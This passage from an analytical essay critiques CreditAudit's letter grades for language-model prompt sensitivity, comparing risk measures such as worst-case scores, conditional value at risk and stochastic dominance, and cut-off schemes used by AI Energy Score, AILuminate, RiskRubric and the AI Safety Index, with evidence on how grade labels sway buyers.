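How much a model's score varies depends on both the test and the type of change made to the prompt. More than half of the variance on GPQA came from the prompt, while on TruthfulQA most of it came from the difficulty of the questions. CreditAudit's results are consistent with this, with an average σ of 3.2 points on GPQA and 2.5 on TruthfulQA. Damage to words, such as typing errors or random spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 points, averaged over six tests, but paraphrasing lowered it by only 0.4. For GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning,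 the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. A good grade earned under tidy system prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles careless typing by users.

A model that answers correctly under every version of a question may still be somewhat unstable. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much particular combinations of words in a question contributed to a model's score for the right answer. In their case studies, 60 to 80% of the important combinations changed sign or greatly changed in strength after a trivial edit to the prompt, even though the answer stayed the same. These internal changes are a poor basis for a grade because buyers depend on the answers, but they do suggest that a model can pass ten templates and still be close to failing an eleventh.

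### Bad surprises and good ones

Even without all of this noise, σ would still penalise improvement, which is a more basic problem. Seed-1.6 scored 84.00 under template 09, the best overall result of any model in the audit. That one result accounts for a third of the total squared distance in its σ. Without it, Seed-1.6's σ would be 1.05 instead of 1.24, so its best result made it look riskier.

The simplest alternative is the score under the worst template. The figures below are calculated from the raw scores.

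| Model | Grade | Mean score | Worst template | Fall from mean to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | AAA | 81.87 | 80.33 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | BBB | 67.27 | 63.33 | 3.93 |
| GLM-4.5 | AA | 66.80 | 64.33 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | AAA | 59.13 | 57.00 | 2.13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | BBB | 54.80 | 50.00 | 4.80 |

Qwen3-32B has the highest grade, AAA, and Flash-Lite has the lowest. But Flash-Lite's worst overall score is better than Qwen3-32B's best, 61.00, so someone who chose Qwen3-32B for its grade would have got a less accurate model under all ten templates.

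The worst score has drawbacks too. It rests on a single result, and it tends to fall as an evaluator adds templates, so worst scores from audits with different numbers of templates are not comparable. It also adds very little information beyond the mean in this pool, since both rank the 13 models in the same order, except that GLM-4.5 and Flash-Lite change places. The drop from the mean to the worst score is a better measure of steadiness, and by that measure GLM-4.5-Air is the least steady model, not Flash-Lite.

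Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, depends less on a single result. It is the average outcome within a chosen share of the worst cases, often the worst 5%. With ten templates, the measure for the worst 20% is the average of the two lowest scores, which is 63.33 for Flash-Lite and 64.67 for GLM-4.5. The worst 5% would be half a template, so the usual 5% version requires far more templates than CreditAudit has. Applying the measure to individual right-or-wrong answers doesn't help either, because any model that misses more than 5% of the questions has only wrong answers in its worst 5%.

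Averaging a model's worst answers works better when answers can vary in how bad they are. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three AI models score each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. They combined the four scores into one risk figure per answer, then averaged that figure over the worst 5% of each model's answers, or about 45. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.69, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had the highest, 8.40.

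Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide large differences in tail risk, the severity of the worst outcomes, but their results for overall risk support this only weakly. They write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but no two of the 11 models do. The two measures rank only one pair of models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower average risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a higher tail risk (3.78 against 3.50). The scores also depend on the judges, two of which were among the models tested, and a model can lower its measured risk by refusing to answer.

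### Comparing all the outcomes at once

Comparing models by stochastic dominance avoids having to pick one number. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) brought this idea from economics to AI models. One model has first-order dominance over another if its worst result is at least as good as the other's worst, its second-worst at least as good as the other's second-worst, and so on up to the best. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then prefer the dominant model, whatever their attitude to risk.

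Second-order dominance is easier to achieve because it requires only that the average of the worst k results is at least as high for every k. That is enough for anyone averse to risk to prefer the model. Nitsure and colleagues point out that conditional value at risk agrees with this ordering but standard deviation does not. For example, if one model always scores 60 and another scores 60 half the time and 70 the other half, the second is never worse, but its standard deviation is 5 and the first model's is 0. A rule that puts low σ first would therefore choose the first model, even though the second is better.

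Their own experiment shows that the choice of measure can matter. They combined eight automatic quality metrics for each answer and compared several language models on 5,000 examples. Flan-T5, an older Google model, ranked sixth by its average win rate against the others, but close to last when they compared the whole distributions.

Applied to CreditAudit's overall scores, the method ranks all but one of the 78 pairs formed by the 13 models, without using σ. First-order dominance settles 76 pairs, always in favour of the model with the higher mean, and second-order dominance settles one more, Qwen3-32B over DeepSeek V3. The exception is GLM-4.5 against Flash-Lite, where GLM-4.5 has the better worst score and Flash-Lite has the better average. For every other pair, a buyer who cares only about accuracy, and pays the same price for both models, can ignore the grades. Fluctuation may still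 cost money, as Song and colleagues argue, because a developer may have to retest after every change of prompt. But a grade based on that argument should measure the cost of retesting, which σ does not.

Single tests leave more room for disagreement. On MMLU-Pro, Flash-Lite averages 68.6 and Qwen3-32B 62.2, but neither dominates the other. Over its three worst templates, Flash-Lite averages 55.7, against 59.0 for Qwen3-32B. Over the four worst, Flash-Lite is slightly ahead. A cautious buyer could reasonably choose either, depending on whether those two bad results came from lost ability or a fault in the parser.

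## Setting the cut-offs between grades

Once an evaluator has chosen a number to grade, it has to decide where to set the cut-offs between grades. AI grading schemes use at least four methods: equal shares of the pool, equal widths of the measured range, multiples of a reference model's score, and fixed bands. These methods give quite different grades to the same 13 CreditAudit models. The effect of adding or removing a model from the pool also depends on the method.

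### Equal shares of the pool

CreditAudit divides its pool at the quartiles. An evaluator can do this without knowing what level of fluctuation is good, which helps with a new measure that has no track record. The method also uses every letter. The grades depend only on the order of the models, so one extreme value can't distort the other models' grades. Song and colleagues would have assigned the same 13 grades if they had used the variance (σ²) instead of σ, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order.

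The drawback, as with any grading on a curve, is that each model's grade depends on which other models are in the pool. Using quartiles is also only a convention, and the same models would have received different letters with thirds or fifths.

### Equal widths of the measured range

AI Energy Score rates models from one to five stars by how much electricity they use. The project runs every model on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, measures the watt-hours the processor uses for 1,000 queries, and averages ten runs. *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, introduced the scheme with 166 models across ten tasks and compared the stars to the efficiency ratings on household appliances.

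The project's documentation describes two different rules for assigning stars as if they were one. The first divides the energy range for a task into five bands of equal width. The second gives one star to the 20% of models that use the most energy and five stars to the 20% that use the least, so each band holds the same number of models. The two rules agree only if the models are spread evenly over the range.

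The star ratings on the AI Energy Score leaderboard settle the question, but the leaderboard's code on Hugging Face doesn't, because it reads finished ratings from a data file. In December 2025, the leaderboard listed 12 image generators, which used between 186.81 and 1,639.85 watt-hours. If that range is divided into five equal sections, each is about 291 watt-hours wide.

| Section of the range (watt-hours) | Stars under equal widths | Models in the section | Models with that many stars on the leaderboard |
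|---|---|---|---|
| 186.8 to 477.4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 477.4 to 768.0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 768.0 to 1,058.6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,058.6 to 1,349.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,349.2 to 1,639.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Equal shares would have put two or three models in each group. The ratings for text classification and extracting answers from text also fit equal widths, not equal shares, so the project almost certainly uses equal widths.

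An advantage of equal widths is that the gap in stars gives some indication of the size of a difference. Two image generators rated together and two stars apart must differ by at least one full section, or 291 watt-hours. Under equal shares, models two grades apart could be almost identical.

Equal-width sections work poorly when a few models use far more energy than the rest. In the answer-extraction task, 15 of the 18 models get five stars, even though some of the 15 use more than 500 times as much energy as others. The largest model uses 178.13 watt-hours, which makes each section so wide that the differences among the small models disappear. Sections of equal ratio would separate them better. If each star covered a roughly fivefold difference in energy, the 18 models would split into groups of 5, 5, 3, 2 and 3. An evaluator who uses equal widths therefore also has to choose a linear or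 logarithmic scale, which isn't necessary when each grade gets an equal share of the models.

The documentation says that all the stars will be recalculated about every six months as new models arrive, while each model's watt-hours stay fixed. The December 2025 leaderboard apparently didn't follow this policy. The stars of all 44 text generators with fewer than 20 billion parameters fit separate calculations for the February and December batches. In this class, Microsoft's phi-4, tested in February, used 28.74 watt-hours and had one star, while Google's gemma-3-4b-pt, tested in December, used 34.39 and had four. A buyer who chose between these two by their stars would have picked the less efficient model.

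Recalculating would have fixed that contradiction but caused another problem, because the December batch included an IBM model that used 81.82 watt-hours, nearly three times as much as phi-4. With both batches in one range, phi-4 would have risen from one star to four, and 42 of the 44 models would have had four or five stars.

AI Energy Score offers sample contract wording for buyers, under which a "material deviation" from the disclosed score may count as a breach. If the parties take "score" to mean the stars, a supplier could be in breach because other companies released more efficient models. A contract that specifies watt-hours avoids this problem.

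### Multiples of a reference model

The safety benchmark AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, compares each system with a reference. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, the evaluator first works out the percentage of responses that break its rules, then divides it by the reference's percentage:

relative ratio = system's violation rate / reference's violation rate

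| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate below 0.1%, whatever the reference scores |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio of at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

The reference comes from "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues use the worse score of the two that do best on the benchmark. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems get Good or better. It also gives the middle grade a practical meaning, since a Good system is roughly as safe as a small model that anyone can download.

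A small change in how the reference is defined can move the whole scale. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024, with four rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Gemma 2 9b, one of the two accessible systems, was rated Very Good. It must therefore have had at most half the reference's violations, so the reference score must have come from the other accessible system. If the rule had used the better of their two scores, that other system would have had a ratio of at least 2 and dropped from Good to Fair or lower.

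A ratio can cancel out some measurement error, but not all of it. AILuminate uses AI models to judge the responses, and they wrongly flag harmless answers more often than they miss harmful ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this does limited damage to the grades because the same bias affects the reference. They are only partly right, because false alarms push every ratio towards 1, and so push grades towards the middle. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers. A system that actually breaks the rules 1% of the time would appear to do so 2.98% of the time, and a reference with a true rate of 4% would appear to have a rate of 5.92%. The ratio would rise from 0.25 to just over 0.50, and the system would get Good instead of Very Good.

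The fixed requirement for Excellent lacks this protection. According to MLCommons, the official test has 12,000 prompts, so an Excellent system can have at most 11 violations. At the same 2% false-alarm rate, a system with no violations would appear to have about 240. Unless MLCommons corrects for these errors, they may affect whether a system gets the top grade more than its actual violations do.

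### Fixed bands

With fixed bands, a grade depends only on the model's own score. RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's report card for AI models, uses fixed bands. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reports that the scheme launched with more than 40 models and tested each with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts. Each model receives sub-ratings in six areas, called pillars, and *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) explains that a formula combines them into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. The *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) applies standardised thresholds to the scores.

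Fixed thresholds keep grades comparable only while the score is calculated the same way. In June 2026, Catteddu announced that RiskRubric would drop its reputation pillar, which had counted for 5% of the score, and add one for excessive agency (whether a system stays within its assigned limits), worth 16%. The weight of security would fall from 25% to 20%, and those of reliability and privacy from 20% each to 16%. Transparency and safety would each rise from 15% to 16%.

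A hypothetical model that scores 60 on transparency, safety and excessive agency, and 90 on everything else, would total 81.0 under the old weights and 75.6 under the new ones. If a B began at 80, as it does in many schools, the model would drop to a C without any change in its behaviour.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also uses fixed bands. It averages experts' grades for each company across six domains. The averages appear to be rounded down to a letter grade, so a company needs 2.3 for a C+ and 2.7 for a B−. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic led with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. CreditAudit's quartile rule would have given the top three companies AAA, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' view that even the leaders do poorly.

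Fixed bands can still exaggerate small changes. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute had scored OpenAI at 2.31 and Google DeepMind at 2.08. OpenAI then lost 0.03 points and dropped from C+ to C, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and kept its C. Between the editions, two of the eight experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators to the existing 35. Any of these changes could easily account for OpenAI's 0.03-point drop.

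Justifying where the bands begin is harder. CreditAudit could have drawn its lines at 1 and 2 percentage points, which would have put two models in the best group, seven in the middle and four in the worst. But no evidence suggests that a model becomes risky at 2 points. Credit rating agencies can compare their grades with default rates, but nobody has collected similar evidence for σ.

### One set of fluctuations under three rules

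The table below applies the three relative methods to CreditAudit's published fluctuations. The equal-width method divides the range from 0.63 to 2.63 into four bands of 0.50 points, with cut-offs at 1.13, 1.63 and 2.13. AILuminate's definition of a reference doesn't work here, because Llama 3 8B is the only open model in the pool with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column instead uses the median fluctuation, 1.57, as the reference, so its cut-offs are 0.79, 2.36 and 4.71.

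| Model | Fluctuation (σ) | Equal shares | Equal widths | Multiples of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 0.63 | AAA | AAA | Very Good |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | AAA | AAA | Very Good |
| Seed-1.6 | 1.24 | AAA | AA | Good |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.30 | AAA | AA | Good |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.43 | AA | AA | Good |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.51 | AA | AA | Good |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.57 | AA | AA | Good |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.79 | A | A | Good |
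| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.81 | A | A | Good |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.04 | A | A | Good |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.09 | BBB | A | Good |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2.25 | BBB | BBB | Good |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.63 | BBB | BBB | Fair |

Splitting the 13 models into equal shares gives groups of 4, 3, 3 and 3, while splitting the range into equal widths gives groups of 2, 5, 4 and 2. With cut-offs at multiples of the median, ten models get Good, only one gets a lower grade, and none gets Poor. AILuminate's bands suit violation rates, which can be many times higher for one system than for another. The largest fluctuation in CreditAudit is only about four times the smallest, so most models fall in the wide middle band.

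The choice of reference also affects the grades. If the reference were the second-steadiest model, as in AILuminate, its fluctuation would be 0.72. No model would then get Very Good, two would get Good, nine Fair and two Poor. With the same σ of 2.09, Llama 3 8B could therefore be graded BBB, A, Good or Fair.

### When the pool changes

Llama 3 8B is one of the two oldest models in CreditAudit and by far the weakest, so an evaluator updating the audit might well remove it. The cut-offs, using the usual method of calculating quartiles, would then move from 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04 to about 1.29, 1.54 and 1.87. Qwen3-32B would fall from AAA to AA, Kimi-K2 from AA to A, and Llama 3.3 70B from A to BBB, even though their scores had not changed.

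These were the three models exactly on the cut-offs. With 12 models, each grade holds exactly three, so AAA has one place fewer than before. If the evaluator removes an AAA model, no other grade changes. Removing an AA model downgrades one other model, removing an A model downgrades two, and removing a BBB model downgrades three. Dropping a single model therefore lowers the grade of at least one other in nine of the 13 possible cases, and it never raises any.

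Additions matter too. Three new models with fluctuations of 3.0 would move the cut-offs to about 1.40, 1.80 and 2.35. DeepSeek V3 would rise from A to AA, and Llama 3 8B and GLM-4.5-Air from BBB to A. A company that refuses models graded BBB would then accept both of them, only because the pool had acquired three worse models. (A developer could even enter weak models on purpose to improve the grades of its others.)

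New models may well fluctuate less than old ones. Adding three models with fluctuations of 0.5 would downgrade six of the original 13, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the second-lowest fluctuation in the pool.

The next table counts how many of the original models would change grade under each method.

| Change to the pool | Equal shares | Equal widths | Multiples of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
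| Remove Llama 3 8B | 3 down | none | none |
| Add three models at 3.0 | 3 up | 3 up | 1 up |
| Add three models at 0.5 | 6 down | 1 down | 1 down |
| Add one model at 10 | none | 11 up | none |

Equal-width cut-offs depend only on the highest and lowest values, so removing a model in between doesn't change them. But adding one extreme model, with a value of 10, widens the range so much that all 13 original models get AAA. Multiples of the median are the most stable of the three methods in this pool, mostly because they hardly distinguish between the models.

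### Irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a standard condition in voting theory, best known from the work of economist Kenneth Arrow. In its simplest form, it requires that the comparison between two options depend only on those two. If voters prefer one candidate to another, the entry of a third shouldn't reverse the result.

Quantile grades violate this condition, though fairly mildly. Seed-1.6 and Qwen3-32B were both AAA, but removing Llama 3 8B puts Seed-1.6 a grade higher. Kimi-K2 was a grade above DeepSeek V3, but after the removal both are A. A change in the pool can move two models into different grades or into the same one, but it can't grade the less steady model above the steadier one, because all the grades come from a single list in a fixed order.

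When a ranking combines several tests, removing some models can reverse the order of others. One common way to combine tests is the win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Each CreditAudit model is compared with 12 others on three tests, for a total of 36 comparisons. Based on average accuracy, Kimi-K2 wins 22 of them and Seed-1.6-Flash wins 21, so Kimi-K2 ranks higher. If the evaluator removes the two DeepSeek models, Kimi-K2 loses six wins because it had beaten both on all three tests. Seed-1.6-Flash loses only four because it had beaten them only on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Seed-1.6-Flash then ranks higher, with 17 wins out of 30 to Kimi-K2's 16.

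The reversal happens because ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. Seed-1.6-Flash trails Kimi-K2 by 13 points on TruthfulQA, and each of the seven other models that happen to score between them lowers its rank. Average scores avoid this problem, since Seed-1.6-Flash averages 70.77 and Kimi-K2 averages 63.97 whichever other models the evaluator includes. An evaluator who wants to grade several tests together should therefore combine the scores before converting them into ranks or letters.

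### Progress and full top grades

Like equal shares, equal widths and reference multiples hide progress by the whole field. If all 13 fluctuations in CreditAudit halved, the range and the median would halve too, and no model would change grade under any of the three methods. Reference multiples can even lower a model's grade when it has improved. If every fluctuation fell by 0.5 points instead, GLM-4.5-Air would drop from Good to Fair, because its new value of 1.75 would be more than 1.5 times the new median of 1.07.

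AILuminate has this property by design. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to get safer over time, which would raise the standard for everyone. A chatbot that stays the same could then lose its grade in a later version. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* therefore require anyone who advertises a grade to state the benchmark's version, the language and the date of retrieval, and forbid comparisons between versions. These rules prevent misleading claims, but a buyer still cannot tell from the grades whether this year's chatbots are safer than last year's.

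A simple alternative is to calculate the cut-offs once and keep them. If Song and colleagues fixed theirs at 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04, adding or removing models later would not change existing grades, and improvements would show. But if the fluctuations of all 13 models then halved, 12 models would get AAA and the other AA, so the grades would reflect the progress but no longer be useful for choosing between models.

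The same thing happened to the European Union's energy label for household appliances, which originally ran from A to G. As appliances improved and more of them reached the top class, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++, which left shoppers comparing products that nearly all had some kind of A. In March 2021 it returned to an A to G scale for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, with much stricter requirements. A product that had been A+++ could become a B or lower without using any more electricity.

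The EU's rules also call for each rescaling to leave class A empty at first, with the aim that most models take at least ten years to reach it. The European Commission must consider another rescaling once 30% of the products sold are in class A, or 50% are in classes A and B, if it expects further technical progress. Between rescalings, the boundaries stay fixed, so grades from different years remain comparable, and the label always shows energy use in kilowatt-hours.

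An AI evaluator could copy most of this, although ten years is far too long when models are out of date within months. It could publish the raw number beside each grade, announce in advance what would trigger a rescaling, and show old and new grades together for one edition. Leaving the top grade empty is harder for a measure like σ because of the noise floor. If just 3% of CreditAudit's 300 questions were coin flips for a model, that floor would be about 0.5 points. An AAA reserved for fluctuations below 0.5 would then depend partly on luck, so the evaluator would need to ask more questions before it could leave the top grade empty.

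## What a letter hides about the size of differences

Wherever an evaluator sets the cut-offs, some nearly equal models will get different letters, and some very different ones will share a letter. In CreditAudit, Llama 3.3 70B gets an A with a fluctuation of 2.04 points, while Llama 3 8B gets a BBB with 2.09. Qwen3-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash both get AAA, although Qwen3-32B's fluctuation of 1.30 is about twice Seed-1.6-Flash's 0.63.

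### Gaps between neighbours

A single answer could reverse the order of the two Llama models, each of which gave 3,000 answers over the ten templates. One more correct answer from Llama 3.3 70B under template 03, where it already did best, would raise its σ to 2.10, and the two models would swap grades.

Models that are much further apart can share a letter. With the 13 models in order of σ, the three widest gaps between neighbours are 0.52 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed-1.6), 0.38 (GLM-4.5-Air and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 0.23 (DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B), and each falls within a single grade. The gaps at the cut-offs are only 0.13, 0.22 and 0.05. They total 0.40 points, less than the 0.52-point gap within AAA.

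### How much information survives

To measure the loss, we can replace each model's σ with the average for its grade (0.97 for AAA, 1.50 for AA, 1.88 for A and 2.32 for BBB) and see how much of the variance remains. The squared distances of the 13 published values from their overall average add up to 3.97 before the replacement and 3.40 after it, so the grades keep 86% of the variance. Quartile groups also keep 86% of the variance of a normal distribution.

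That is a best case, because it assumes the reader knows the average σ for each grade. It also makes the grades look more informative than they are, because variance is in squared units. A guess at a model's σ based on its grade's average would typically be off by 0.21 points, compared with 0.55 for a guess based on the whole pool's average, so the grades remove a little over 60% of the typical error.

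The average loss is modest because most values lie fairly close to the average of their group. The exceptions are mostly in the outer groups, which cover the extremes. The two outer groups account for 91% of the loss in CreditAudit, where they are AAA and BBB, and 87% in a normal distribution.

Errors near a boundary are a separate problem because they add up when a buyer compares two models. Llama 3.3 70B looks 0.16 points steadier than it is when judged by its grade average, and Llama 3 8B looks 0.23 points less steady. Neither error is large, but together they increase the apparent difference between the models from 0.05 points to 0.44.

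Long tails are worse. An exponential distribution has many small values and a few very large ones, and quartile groups keep only 74% of its variance. The top quarter alone accounts for 94% of the loss. CreditAudit's fluctuations on MMLU-Pro have such a tail because of Flash-Lite's collapse under two templates. If Song and colleagues had graded that test separately, BBB would have run from 3.84 to 11.07 points, and the grades would have kept only 61% of the variance. (Bonds with the same letter can differ widely in risk too, and Moody's introduced a finer scale in 1982.)

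How much a letter hides also depends on the cut-offs. Equal-width bands keep 94% of the variance in CreditAudit's overall fluctuations because they follow the gaps between models better. Bands based on multiples of the median keep only 72% because they give ten models the same grade.

### What statisticians object to

Medical researchers often divide measurements such as weight or blood pressure into groups, and statisticians have long criticised the practice. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, considered the simplest version, which splits patients into two groups at the median. This loses about as much information as discarding a third of the data if the measurement is normally distributed, and more than half if it is exponentially distributed. Using more groups reduces the loss a lot, and Altman and Royston (2006), in *The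 cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that it can be quite small with four or five.

Several of the objections in *Against quantiles* (Bennette and Vickers, 2012) concern regression, which estimates how a measurement relates to an outcome. Grouping measurements makes it harder to detect a real relationship and to adjust for other factors. If researchers record age only as "young" or "old", for instance, they can't fully separate the effect of age from that of a treatment. Using quartiles also tends to lead to repeated testing. The paper describes a study that compared each of the three taller quarters of its participants with the shortest quarter to see whether height was related to Alzheimer's disease. Among men, only one of the three comparisons was statistically significant, and that was the one the researchers reported in their abstract.

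A model's name can still have AAA beside it. But anyone who later studies whether unsteady models fail more often in use should use σ itself, because the letter hides the size of the differences between models.

Researchers sometimes try many cut-offs and keep the one that best separates patients with good and bad outcomes. According to Royston and colleagues, this raises the chance of a false positive from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50%. An evaluator who moved grade boundaries until the grades matched a list of known failures would have the same problem. CreditAudit avoids it because Song and colleagues used quartiles.

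Readers will tend to treat everything with the same letter as alike, and Bennette and Vickers show how wrong that can be for any group of this kind. In a study of arsenic and bladder cancer, the top quarter of men had between 0.161 and 17.5 micrograms of arsenic per gram of toenail, a range of more than 100-fold. In their example of a blood test for prostate cancer, the average risk in the top quarter was 30%, but it was 22% for men between the 75th and 85th percentiles and 54% for those in the top 5%.

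BBB has no upper limit either, so a model with a fluctuation of 20 points would get the same grade as Llama 3 8B. This matters less for now because the overall fluctuations in CreditAudit vary much less than the arsenic levels.

Quartiles from different samples are also hard to compare. Bennette and Vickers cite two studies of colon cancer surgery that disagreed about whether patients did better in busier hospitals. One defined its least busy quarter as hospitals with 57 or fewer cases in six years, while the other used fewer than 61 cases in three years. Two audits with different pools of models could set cutoffs for AAA that differ just as much.

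These critics accept that decisions often need categories. A doctor has to treat a patient or not, and Royston and colleagues call two classes "necessary and sensible" in the clinic. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* defends a role for categories in research too. But a useful cut-off marks a point where the decision should change, and CreditAudit's cut-offs are chosen only to divide the pool into quarters.

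### Testing the selection rule

For agents, Song and colleagues recommend selecting for low σ first and then for the highest mean score. Applied to the full pool, this rule picks Seed-1.6, the same model the mean alone would pick. The rule matters only when the grade and the mean disagree.

Of the 78 pairs of models, 63 have different grades. In 11 of those, the model with the worse grade has the higher mean. In ten of the 11, that model also does at least as well as the other at every rank, from worst template to best. In six, including Flash-Lite (BBB) against Qwen3-32B (AAA), the lower-graded model's worst overall score is higher than the other model's best.

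This could easily lead a buyer to the wrong model. Nine of the 13 models have weights that anyone can download, and some companies will use only such models because they want to run them on their own machines. Qwen3-32B, with a mean of 59.13, is the only one of the nine with an AAA, so the rule selects it. GLM-4.5 has an AA and a mean of 66.80, and its worst score is more than 3 points above Qwen3-32B's best. The buyer would give up over 7 points of accuracy to reduce σ by 0.21.

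If the buyer instead graded the nine downloadable models as a separate pool, the AAA cut-off would rise to 1.51. GLM-4.5 would then get AAA too, and the rule would select it.

Song and colleagues reasonably reply that overall accuracy is the wrong test for a specialised application, and they advise buyers to check the benchmark closest to their own work. For a buyer whose work resembles MMLU-Pro, Flash-Lite is 8 to 13 points more accurate than Qwen3-32B under eight templates, but 6 points less accurate under template 04 and 16 points less accurate under template 07. A company could lose a lot by changing its prompt without testing it, but if it tested each new prompt before release, it would probably notice such a large drop and keep the old one.

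### When steadiness is worth more than accuracy

The case that Song and colleagues make for steadiness rests on long agent tasks, which fail if any step fails. A model that gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p* finishes a share *pⁿ* of them, so a buyer who needs a share *R* finished needs

p ≥ R^(1/n)

For 20 steps and a required share of 60%, each step has to succeed 97.5% of the time.

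One hypothetical model gets 98% of steps right under every prompt. Another gets 99.2% right under half of the prompts and 97.2% under the rest, an average of 98.2%. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, the steady model finishes 67% of its tasks whatever the prompt. The less steady one finishes 85% under the good prompts and 57% under the bad ones, an average of 71%.

| Share of tasks the buyer needs finished | Steady model meets it | Less steady model meets it |
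|---|---|---|
| 50% | Under every prompt | Under every prompt |
| 60% | Under every prompt | Under half |
| 80% | Under none | Under half |

Steadiness affects the buyer's choice only in the middle row, where the requirement is above the less steady model's worst result but within what the steady model can deliver. Both models meet a lower requirement, and the steady model consistently falls short of a higher one.

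Without a minimum requirement, fluctuation between prompts does no harm in this example. Even if the less steady model averaged only 98% per step, with 99% under half of the prompts and 97% under the others, it would finish 68.1% of its tasks on average, compared with 66.8% for the steady one. Over 20 steps, the good prompts raise the completion rate slightly more than the bad ones lower it. Long tasks therefore make a high mean more valuable, but not, by themselves, a low σ. The calculation assumes that all failed tasks are equally bad. If some failures are much worse than others, such as an agent deleting a customer's data, the buyer should measure those failures directly.

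The same reasoning applies to Qwen3-32B and Flash-Lite on MMLU-Pro. This table shows how many of the ten templates each model reaches a required score with.

| Required MMLU-Pro score | Qwen3-32B (AAA) | Flash-Lite (BBB) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 9 |
| 55 | 10 | 8 |
| 60 | 8 | 8 |
| 65 | 2 | 8 |
| 70 | 0 | 8 |

Qwen3-32B is the safer choice when the required score is from 46 to 59. Above 61, Flash-Lite is safer despite its collapses. A buyer should therefore set the required score first and then count how often each model reaches it. Neither the grade nor σ can replace this count, which the "low σ first" rule omits.

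### Do readers look past the label?

These distortions would matter less if buyers read the numbers beneath the letters. Economists have compared nearly identical things on opposite sides of a cut-off to see whether people do this.

Yelp rounds restaurants' average ratings to the nearest half-star, so two restaurants with nearly the same average can display different ratings. *Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) found that an extra half-star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* estimates that an extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9%, but has no effect on chain restaurants. Diners presumably know what to expect from a chain, so a grade may likewise matter most to buyers who know little else about a model. But because Yelp displays the rounded rating prominently, these studies don't show what diners would do if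 the exact average appeared beside it.

Energy labels on British homes show both a score from 1 to 100 and a band from A to G. The cut-off between bands D and C, for example, falls between scores of 68 and 69. *The simpler the better?* (Sejas-Portillo, Moro and Stowasser, 2025) studied over 7 million property sales and still found jumps in price at the cut-offs. Buyers paid between £1,100 and £8,500 extra for the better band, depending on the cut-off, according to LSE's *UK home buyers are overpaying for properties with higher energy efficiency rating* (2025). Owners whose homes fell just short of a better band were up to almost 20% more likely to make improvements before selling.

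Inattentive buyers may be only part of the explanation. *Energy Labels, House Prices, and Efficiency Misreporting* (Lu and Spaenjers, 2023), another study of home energy labels, found that sellers' asking prices also jumped at the cut-offs, and that misreporting had put many scores just on the better side of a cut-off. An AI developer whose model narrowly missed AAA would have a similar incentive to adjust it for the ten templates.

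*What's in a Grade?* (Figlio and Lucas, 2004) found that Florida schools' letter grades affected house prices even after accounting for test scores and the other components of the grades. Letters can also change how people judge the same performance. Jacobsen, Saultz and Snyder (2013, *Phi Delta Kappan*) showed over 1,100 people a school report card that used a letter, a percentage or a word. People were more satisfied with a school graded "A" than with one described as "90% proficient" or "Advanced", although these were meant to be equivalent. They were much less satisfied with a "C" than with "Basic".

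Henderson and Davis (2024), in *Making the Grade*, found a similar effect when Louisiana replaced star ratings for school districts with letters. Under the letters, residents rated their schools 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale where about 40% of pupils performed at grade level, and 0.23 points higher where 75% did. The survey asked residents to answer with a letter grade, so some may have repeated the state's. Even so, the weaker districts' old label, "academically unacceptable", was hardly milder than the D that replaced it.

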